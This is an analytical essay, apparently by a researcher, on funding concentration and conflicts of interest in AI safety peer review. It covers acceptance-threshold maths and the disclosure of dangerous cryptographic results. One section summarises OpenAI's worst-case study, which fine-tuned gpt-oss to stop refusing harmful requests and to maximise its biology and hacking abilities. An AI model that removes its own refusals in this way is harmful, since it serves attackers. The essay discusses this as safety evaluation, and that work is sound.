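According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient Giving conceded in 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues that a better test of concentration than market share is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. For many grantees, no one could. Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for donors and would benefit if more of them set up on their own, has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" It's easy to imagine a reviewer asking the same question.

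Some public money is now arriving. AI Forge, run by the NSF and the US defense research agency DARPA, offers American universities about $1.5 million per award for research on interpretability, control and robustness. A researcher funded by such a grant is in much the same position as a theoretical computer scientist.

### Funders who invested in Anthropic

Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million from a group that included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic (Anthropic, 2021). Schmidt and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences, another of the eight smaller funders in the table. So four of the thirteen funders either invested in Anthropic in 2021 or get their money from someone who did. Those four gave about 85 percent of the 2025 total and expect to give about 64 percent of this year's.

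The announcement doesn't show who still owns which stakes. Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work it funds.

An investment also doesn't reliably show what a funder wants. Tallinn's stated grant priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, none of which would obviously raise the value of Anthropic's shares. A university researcher with an SFF grant who reviews an Anthropic paper owns no shares in the company and has never worked there. Any influence SFF has on the review probably comes through Tallinn's opinions about AI, which are public.

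### What the funders' own rules cover

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers its staff. Employees who investigate grants must keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then decides whether telling the other approvers is enough, or whether the employee should withdraw or someone independent should evaluate the grant. That decision depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Coefficient also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and forbids them to trade in companies on a restricted list.

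These rules are sensible for deciding who gets a grant, but they don't cover what grantees do afterward, such as reviewing each other's papers. It would be odd if they did, because a funder that told its grantees which papers they could review would have more influence over peer review than it has now.

Researchers in the field help to allocate money at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve *Recommenders* estimated the value of giving each applicant a little more money, and adjusted their estimates as they talked to each other. Jaan Tallinn, a funder, similarly specified how much he wanted to rely on each Recommender. Software combined the estimates, and he could adjust the result.

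The process deliberately favors projects that at least one Recommender is excited about. This resembles the FOCS chair's rule that an accepted paper should have a champion. A Recommender who objects to a grant can say so publicly, and the list marks that grant with an asterisk, as it does for two of the 2025 grants.

Recommenders' own organizations may apply. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were two of the six Recommenders on the main track. Their institute received recommendations for $1,607,000 in that round, $1,561,000 of it from a different track where neither served. Theory committees handle their own members' papers in roughly the same way.

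But SFF also lets Recommenders stay anonymous, as three did in 2025. Around 40 other people, called Speculators, can each approve faster grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and some of them are anonymous too. A program chair could therefore assign a paper to someone who is deciding on its author's grant without the chair or the author knowing, and only the reviewer could prevent it.

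The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), combines public money with money from developers. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and chose 60 after expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

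OpenAI provided £5.6 million, or about a fifth of the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI puts the amount at $7.5 million and says the money doesn't influence selection and only lets more of the already vetted projects go ahead. This is about the best arrangement possible for a developer's money, since AISI's reviewers choose the grantees, but grantees may still hope that OpenAI contributes again. A grantee who reviews an OpenAI paper has less reason to be kind than someone funded directly by the company, though perhaps a little more than someone with no connection to it.

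### The ACM rule, read literally

The ACM policy lists two kinds of funding tie: between a funder or program manager and an awardee, and between recipients of joint funding. A tie counts if it existed in the past two years or is likely within the next year.

The policy bars a Coefficient employee who approved a researcher's grant last year from reviewing that researcher's paper, and it bars two professors who share a grant from reviewing each other's. But two people with separate grants from Coefficient have no listed conflict, even if both depend on that funding for their jobs. The policy's general test, whether a reasonable observer would doubt the reviewer's judgment, might still apply, but applying it to everyone with the same funder would exclude a large part of the field.

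Pooled funds are harder to fit into the rule. If OpenAI counts as a funder of all 60 Alignment Project grants, its employees and the grantees can't review each other's papers. The same would be true of Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. If sharing a funder were also a conflict, the 60 projects would produce 1,770 conflicting pairs, many of them between people who have never met. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT and another to physicists at Stanford working on how to make training predictable, and keeping these two groups from reviewing each other would protect nobody.

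Asking who will decide on the reviewer's next grant would be more useful. A venue could ask each reviewer, "Is an author of this paper, or their employer, likely to influence a decision about your funding in the coming year, or are you likely to influence one about theirs?" An anonymous Recommender could answer yes without explaining why. Two people with unrelated Coefficient grants could both truthfully answer no.

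The question will matter more if Anthropic's employees become major donors. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company's seven cofounders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that other employees had promised shares, which Anthropic said it would match. Transformer estimated in March that the cofounders' pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at the company's valuation then, and the figure would have been several times higher at November's prices. The pledges aren't binding, and much of the money may go to global health. Still, a twentieth of $37.8 billion would be more than all thirteen funders in the table expect to give this year.

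Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Coefficient's predecessor and now works at Anthropic, has said that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Some nonprofits have prepared for this. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down other donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes money from developers. When Transformer's article appeared, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from developers' staff.

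Even METR's policy doesn't cover everyone with a stake, because it is based on job titles. In 2025 SFF recommended $548,000 of Tallinn's money for METR, $428,000 of it on condition that METR raised matching donations elsewhere. Tallinn had led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and the policy misses early investors like him. However, an early investor isn't an executive, and METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public.

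### If a shared funder disqualified reviewers

Suppose a group submits a paper on monitoring AI models for sabotage, and 60 people are qualified to review it. Of the 60, 12 work for the same employer as the authors and another 9 are the authors' recent coauthors, which leaves 39 with neither conflict.

Suppose also that the authors' main funder supports two thirds of the remaining people. If a shared main funder counts as a conflict, 26 drop out and 13 remain. If the venue needs three reviews for each of 20 such papers, or 60 in total, the average load rises from about 1.5 reviews per person to 4.6. A paper on a narrow topic may have no expert left to review it.

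The 13 remaining reviewers would also include a disproportionate number of developers' employees. These employees have salaries and don't need grants, so the funder rule rarely excludes them. If 9 of the 39 work for other developers, they make up 23 percent of the pool before the rule and 69 percent after it. With three reviewers drawn at random, the chance that at least two work for developers rises from 13 percent to 80 percent, even though the rule is meant to make reviewers more independent.

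Combining this rule with a limit of one reviewer per paper who works at a developer would be worse. The 4 people who have neither the same funder nor a job at a developer would have to write at least 40 reviews, or 10 each.

A weaker rule works much better. The venue could let grantees review one another but require that at least one of the three reviewers has a different main funder:

| Rule | Eligible reviewers | Average reviews per person |
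|---|---|---|
| A shared funder doesn't matter | 39 | 1.5 |
| No reviewer may share the authors' main funder | 13 | 4.6 |
| At least one of three must have a different main funder | 39 | 1.5 |

The third rule adds no work in this example because a third of the reviewers (13 of 39) have other funding. These 13 write one review of each of the 20 papers and the 26 grantees write the other two, so reviewers in both groups average about 1.5 reviews. If the funder supported 90 percent of the reviewers, only about 4 would have other funding, and each of them would have to write five reviews.

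The venue would need to define "main funder", perhaps as the source of more than half of someone's salary or research budget. Reviewers would probably tell an editor who their main funder is more readily than how many shares they own, since many grants are already public.

This is also an argument for sub-refereeing, which can bring in reviewers with different funding as well as different expertise. A complexity theorist whom an editor recruits to check a proof probably gets funding from the NSF or its counterpart in another country, and doesn't care what Coefficient thinks. For papers that only alignment researchers can judge, the outside reviewer will often have to be a developer's employee, whose bias at least differs from that of the other two reviewers.

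### Who pays for the venues

Recusal can remove a reviewer from a paper, but not the journal handling it. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, funded the Alignment Journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave supplemental support, and NTT Research gave in-kind support.

SFF also supports organizations connected to the journal. In 2025 it recommended $1,014,000 for Principles of Intelligence, the journal's parent organization, though $994,000 depended on matching donations. It recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, where senior editor Daniel Murfet is head of research, and a total of $222,000 for ALTER and CORAL, where another senior editor, Vanessa Kosoy, works. Parts of the Timaeus and ALTER grants were also conditional.

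Two of the journal's advisers, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Tsimerman, have ties to Coefficient. Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving cofounded, and $10 million for an institute that Tsimerman is setting up. These ties matter mainly if the two advisers hear a complaint.

None of this suggests that SFF has tried to influence a paper. But if an SFF grantee submits one, Murfet and Kosoy may depend on the same funder, and the journal pays its reviewers partly with SFF money. An outsider who disliked the decision would have ample grounds for complaint, even if everyone had behaved well.

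The founder who called developers' money suspect thinks accepting it isn't worth the risk, but would consider personal donations from a developer's current or former employees. The founder hopes the journal will eventually have a broad range of funders. If Anthropic's staff give as much as they have promised, personal donations could become the journal's main source of income.

A broad range of funders shouldn't be hard to find, because journals are cheap. The founders have proposed paying reviewers $3,000 per paper, so reviewing 100 papers a year would cost $300,000, or about half a percent of what SFF expects to give this year. Five funders could pay $60,000 each, and the journal could survive if one of them left in anger. But the low cost also means that a single rich donor could easily pay for most of a field's formal peer review.

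Readers learn less from the name of a pooled fund than from the name of a donor. AISTOF, for example, publishes running totals but no itemized accounts. The Astralis Foundation, another pooled fund, says no single donor dominates it and that it accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. A journal could ask any pooled fund for the same two statements.

Some venues have even closer ties to funders. IASEAI received $1.95 million in 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. ILIAD now gives research grants, so the people who organize a paper's review may also have funded it. Under the ACM rule, whoever approved the grant would have to let someone else handle the paper.

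A venue can turn a sponsor away, as FAccT did in March 2021 when it suspended Google's sponsorship for the year, just before its annual meeting. Less than two weeks earlier, Google had fired Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru's co-lead, and Gebru's disputed paper was on the meeting's program. FAccT had other sponsors and could afford this, but a first-year journal with one main funder would find it much harder.

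### Whether funding changes what researchers find

The best evidence comes from medicine. In the 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies find that a treatment works, the first ratio means about 64 percent of sponsored ones do.

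The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients randomly and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so a referee checking their methods against the usual standards would have passed them. The difference may come from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or from unfavorable studies that were never published. But Lundh and colleagues found one fault that referees could have caught. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83).

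How much of this applies to AI safety depends on who is paying. A developer that tests its own model is in nearly the same position as a drug company testing its own drug, since it sells the product and chooses what to compare it with. But no regulator requires the developer to register its experiments in advance, as drug companies must, so the bias could well be larger.

The evidence is much weaker on harms, which safety papers are mostly about. Sponsored studies reported favorable results on harms 1.37 times as often as other studies, but the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93. That range is compatible with sponsors hiding side effects, but also with sponsored studies reporting more of them.

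The review also doesn't show the effect of philanthropic funding. It treats studies without industry money as the neutral baseline, which in AI safety would include many studies funded by Coefficient.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied social media research, a field closer to AI, and found that researchers with industry ties wrote less about the effects of the platforms' own design. This is a correlation, and companies may prefer to work with people who were already interested in other topics. Either way, reviewers can't correct the imbalance, because they only see papers that have been written.

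A study like the Cochrane review would be difficult in AI safety. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 50 versus 64 percent, researchers would need about 200 papers in each group, all on questions with a recognizable "favorable" answer. They would also need authors supported by neither a developer nor a big philanthropy, and there may not be enough of them.

Defenders of the philanthropies say that foundations have different incentives from companies. A drug company profits from a false result until someone exposes it, whereas a foundation that wants to reduce the risk from AI wastes its own money if it believes one. The foundation should therefore be glad to learn that a danger is smaller than it feared. I think this is largely right about the donors, who could move their money from work on that danger to something else.

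Suppose a researcher discovers that a worrying kind of deception disappears after a small change in training. This is good news, but it also weakens the case for the researcher's next grant, for the program officer's decision to put $20 million into studying deception, and for the reviewer's grant, which came out of the same $20 million. All of them may sincerely want AI to be safe and still look harder for mistakes in the reassuring paper than in an alarming one.

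Donors with Anthropic shares might have the opposite effect. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that Anthropic's employees could shape the field without instructing anyone, because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. The author admits that the employees disagree about many things but thinks enough of them would make similar choices. Nonprofits that made the company look responsible would then grow faster than its critics.

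A field could have both biases at once, with some reviewers too easy on alarming papers and others too easy on reassuring ones, and the two wouldn't cancel out.

Funders' own records could provide some evidence about the first bias. Coefficient knows which of its grantees reported that a danger was smaller than expected, which reported that it was larger, and how often it renewed each group's grants. If it published the two renewal rates, young researchers would have a better idea of whether reporting good news makes renewal less likely.

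## How the cost of a wrong decision changes the rules

How much harm reviewers with a shared bias do depends on how people use the papers their venue accepts. Other theorists may waste months building on a wrong proof that a theory conference accepted. If a safety venue accepts a wrong claim that a model is harmless, a company may release the model.

### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the probability, after review, that a paper is sound. Let L be the cost of accepting an unsound paper and B the cost of rejecting a sound one. Accepting the paper then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pB. A committee that wants the lower cost should accept when

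> p > L / (L + B)

If the two costs, L and B, are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and if L is nine times B, the threshold is 0.9. Nobody can measure L and B exactly, but an editor can usually say which is larger and whether the difference is big.

Rejecting a sound paper or accepting an unsound one does fairly little harm in theoretical computer science. Authors whose sound paper STOC rejected on February 1, 2026 could submit it to FOCS by April 1. If STOC accepted an unsound paper, anyone could keep checking its proof, as Helfgott did with Babai's.

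The threshold affects how much a conflict of interest matters. Suppose a paper is as likely to be sound as unsound before review, and three reviewers are each right 75 percent of the time, whether the paper is sound or not. Each reviewer is three times as likely to approve a sound paper as an unsound one, so each independent approval multiplies the odds that the paper is sound by 3. But if a shared interest makes all three judge the paper the same way, the second and third approvals add no evidence.

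| Three approvals from | Odds that the paper is sound | Probability | Above 0.5? | Above 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | 27 to 1 | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| Two who judge as one, and one independent | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | Yes | No, just short |
| Three who judge as one | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | Yes | No |

A theory committee could therefore tolerate a conflict of interest that a safety venue can't. Even if three friends of the author approved a paper, the committee could still be right to accept it.

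An editor usually won't know whether the reviewers' judgments are independent. Let c be the chance that the three are effectively one. After three approvals, the odds that the paper is sound are

> (0.4219 + 0.3281c) / (0.0156 + 0.2344c)

The odds are 27 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1, but they fall quickly as c rises from 0. Once c passes about 0.16, the odds are below 9 and the probability is below 0.9. So if L is nine times B, a one-in-six chance that the reviewers share an interest is enough to make three approvals inadequate. The remedy is to add another independent reviewer, whose approval would triple the odds, since approval from a fourth reviewer with the same interest wouldn't change them.

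The result also depends on what share of submissions are sound. If only one in four is, three independent approvals raise the odds that a paper is sound to 9 to 1. Three approvals that carry only as much evidence as one raise them only to even, which is below even the threshold for theory papers.

### Reassuring papers and warnings

In AI safety, the harm from wrongly accepting a paper (L) isn't always greater than the harm from wrongly rejecting it (B). Wrongly accepting a paper that reports a model is safe could do great harm. But if a paper warns of a danger, wrongly rejecting it could be worse than wrongly accepting it, because the danger may be real. If B is nine times L for a warning, the threshold is 0.1.

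If three reviewers judge independently and a paper is as likely to be right as wrong before review, a reassuring paper with a threshold of 0.9 needs all three approvals, because two approvals and one rejection give a probability of only 0.75. A warning needs just one approval, because one approval and two rejections still give 0.25. The FOCS chair's rule that an accepted paper should have a champion would suit warnings well, but using it alone for claims that a model is safe would be reckless.

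A venue that applied this rule mechanically would publish many false alarms. Three out of four warnings that convinced only one reviewer would be wrong, and readers would soon stop acting on any of them. The venue would also favor alarming papers in a field where grants may already favor them. A reviewer abstract could limit the damage by explaining why two of the three reviewers were unconvinced.

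Researchers can lower L, the harm done if their reassuring paper is wrong, by claiming less. "The model failed these 200 tests of hacking ability" does much less harm if it's wrong than "the model is safe to release", so reviewers can accept it on weaker evidence.

### Release decisions before peer review

High stakes should affect a committee's rules only if people wait for its decision, and AI companies often don't. OpenAI published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* on August 5, 2025, the same day it released gpt-oss, a language model that anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars could make gpt-oss. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

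The retrained model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of danger in both areas. It did slightly better on some biology tasks than other downloadable models, though the researchers hadn't given those models the same harmful training. They wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

No program committee had judged the paper when OpenAI released the model. OpenAI had shown an early draft to outside reviewers, including METR, but METR (2025) examined only the methods, not whether OpenAI should release the model. ICLR 2026 later accepted the paper, but its reviewers were still at work in November 2025. By then, rejecting the paper couldn't have prevented any harm, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

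In the abstract of the conference version, Wallace and colleagues (2026) no longer mention the decision. They write instead that their results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This sentence suits a scientific paper better because reviewers can ask whether the evidence supports it.

The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 followed a similar pattern. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence included Anthropic's own technical report and risk assessment, as well as evaluations by two British institutes. It classes them all as technical reports and points out that Anthropic redacted key sections of its risk assessment.

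Official reports cite unreviewed work too. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence backed by about thirty governments, cites many preprints. Its January 2025 edition put an asterisk beside sources published by AI companies and beside preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. The asterisk alerts readers to authors' conflicts of interest but doesn't show whether the work is sound.

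The evidence about regulators is thinner. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that the European Union's AI Office treats peer-reviewed research as an input to its standards, but they don't name a paper whose acceptance changed a standard. They also list Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method, among the influential methods published "at or around NeurIPS", but they cite it only as a preprint.

All this supports the objection that acceptance matters little, because companies and governments act on preprints. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. The gpt-oss paper fits both views, since OpenAI didn't wait for reviewers but still sought and got their approval afterward.

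The objection does show that a committee should count only the consequences its own decision can change. If the harm from a preprint has already happened, L is small, and a long review may not be worth the effort. But others may reuse the methods. Wallace and colleagues hope that theirs will guide estimates of harm from future downloadable models. The ICLR reviewers were too late to affect the release of gpt-oss, but if the method underestimates danger, they could still keep the next company from relying on it.

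### A stricter panel for a few papers

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS match the strength of a safety claim to the evidence reviewers can see. Authors would normally publish the prompts, code and scoring rules needed to repeat a test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the material and state publicly whether it was adequate. Authors who couldn't show the material even to the panel could still mention their result as background, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

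The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from academics without ties to AI companies and from government AI safety institutes. Members who had collaborated with the authors in the past five years would have to step aside. The limit is three years at NeurIPS and two at STOC.

The longer period makes sense because the panel would judge the claims with the highest L, and reviewers' independence matters most for those claims. It would exclude too many experts if it applied to every paper in a small field, but the pilot would cover at most five papers a year. The longer period would still not guarantee independence. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff could sit on the panel, runs a grant fund that OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for.

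NeurIPS would need secure facilities and legal agreements to set up the panel. It could start with a cheaper part of the proposal, which only adds five questions to the submission form. These would ask authors to list each safety claim and say exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions.

### Review times and model releases

STOC took 89 days to review its 2026 submissions. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If a committee had reviewed an experiment on GPT-5 on this schedule, OpenAI would have replaced the model twice before the authors got a decision.

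Safety venues haven't been faster so far, as ILIAD's eight-month delay showed. The Alignment Journal's founders hope to publish papers about a month after submission, but they call that goal ambitious and don't expect to meet it at first. OpenAI's two releases were 29 days apart, so even a month can be too long for a paper meant to inform a particular release.

Delay matters less for theorems, which don't go out of date when a company replaces a model, and for papers about training methods that companies will use for years. A venue could therefore keep a normal schedule for most papers and offer a quick, limited review when somebody is about to act on a result.

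Cryptographers did something like this in November 2026. On November 16, Anthropic gave several of them a set of results on lattice cryptography, which protects data using hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards body NIST has based several new standards on it because it is supposed to resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone built a large enough one. Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that solves large enough versions of some of these problems much faster than any known before.

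Two weeks later, the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which concluded that the attack was no practical threat to the current standards. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version. The group used AI models to help estimate that number, and recommended that organizations keep switching to the new standards.

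CIRG's statement doesn't say whether its members had checked every step of Anthropic's proof. It answered the urgent question, and other researchers can check the rest now that the papers are public. When a company is about to rely on a paper, a safety venue could likewise say within two weeks whether the evidence supports that use.

The speed made the group somewhat less formal. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website didn't specify how it would choose what to review or how it would publish its findings. The person who announced the group works at Anthropic, though he said the group was independent of the company.

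CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They include Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped design the schemes behind two of the standards, and Chris Peikert, who helped introduce one of the lattice problems that Anthropic attacked. Few people understand these systems better, but both have an obvious interest in the systems being found safe. The group recommended that NIST approve alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient, which is some evidence that its members weren't just defending their own work. A theory committee would probably want to hear from the designers too, but it would have rules for deciding what part they could play.

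### Work whose methods are dangerous to publish

Publishing some results could do harm because they are correct. L and B don't cover this case. Theory conferences rarely face it outside cryptography, where a proof can also be an attack.

Companies can safely publish an attack on a system nobody uses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a member of CIRG, explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could send people the code and let them watch it recover secret keys. The AES result was only a speedup, so experts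 would still have to check the theorem's wording even if there were a formal proof, as in the Yang–Mills case.

Anthropic held back the lattice papers for two weeks while the cryptographers read them, and rumors spread. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't simply released the work at that point, since it posed no imminent threat. The criticism is fair, though CIRG's assessment probably made the news less alarming.

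Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) kept much more secret. They announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's new standards.

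STOC couldn't review a paper on these weaknesses, because its rules require proofs to be complete and public. Even if STOC let the authors keep the proofs off the web, dozens of committee members and their sub-referees could still see the method.

A few trusted reviewers could test such an attack without learning how it works by generating a new key, keeping the secret part and asking the company to recover it. This only works if the attack is fast enough to run, at least against a weakened version of the algorithm. The reviewers would also learn which algorithm is affected, and the companies are trying to hide that.

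For now, the public has to rely on what governments say about the attack. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The British agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The two governments' judgments count as two approvals if British mathematicians checked the attack themselves, but as only one if they relied on the American analysis.

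People should probably act on the warning whether or not it turns out to be true. If it's false, organizations will have switched early to standards they were supposed to adopt anyway. If it's true and they ignore it, someone may read their secrets. That would be much worse than switching early, so a probability well below one half would justify the switch, even though no conference could accept a paper on such evidence.

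Security conferences have more experience with this than theory conferences, because their authors regularly find flaws in products that people use. The 2024 white paper that Jean-Charles summarizes also advises conferences to guide authors on disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly, and to have a separate ethics committee work alongside the scientific reviewers. Several recent calls for papers from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major security conference, tell authors that they should normally warn the affected companies 45 to 90 days before publication.

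Ninety days is usually enough to fix a program, but it's too short for a mathematical weakness in an algorithm, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. Ninety days from December 5 is March 5, 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems during the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. A sensible embargo would depend on how much of the replacement was done and have a fixed date for reviewing the embargo, but the companies' statement gives no date.

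*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) defends careful disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing research down. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, credits much of the field's strength to open inquiry and independent peer review. She cofounded a company that sells software for computing on encrypted data. Most such software relies on lattices, so she has a stake in public confidence in them. Fortune described the company's business at the top of the article.

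The problem is harder in AI safety because some dangerous methods will never become harmless. A software update can't protect people from a biological weapon, for example. Wallace and colleagues described their harmful training of gpt-oss only in general terms and kept the resulting model private, and ICLR still accepted the paper.

That makes the paper easier to refute than to confirm. An outsider with enough money could retrain gpt-oss by another method and show that it becomes more dangerous than OpenAI found. But if the outsider failed, a cleverer attacker might still succeed. A theorist would recognize the difficulty, because finding an algorithm puts an upper limit on how hard a problem is but doesn't rule out a faster algorithm. Similarly, OpenAI's experiment shows that an attacker can do at least this much harm with gpt-oss. How reassuring the result is depends on whether OpenAI tried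 about as hard as a real attacker would, which the withheld details would help a reviewer judge.

If a venue accepts a paper with secret methods, it should make sure that the authors can't quietly change them later. It could publish a *cryptographic hash* of the full manuscript, a short code that anyone with the text can compute but that doesn't reveal the text. When the authors release the manuscript, readers can compute its hash and confirm that it's the version the reviewers saw.

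The venue would have to add some random text to the manuscript before hashing it, so that nobody could use the hash to confirm a guess at the contents. Shortly before Anthropic published its lattice results, a cryptographer who had seen them posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, somebody used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one title matched the hash.
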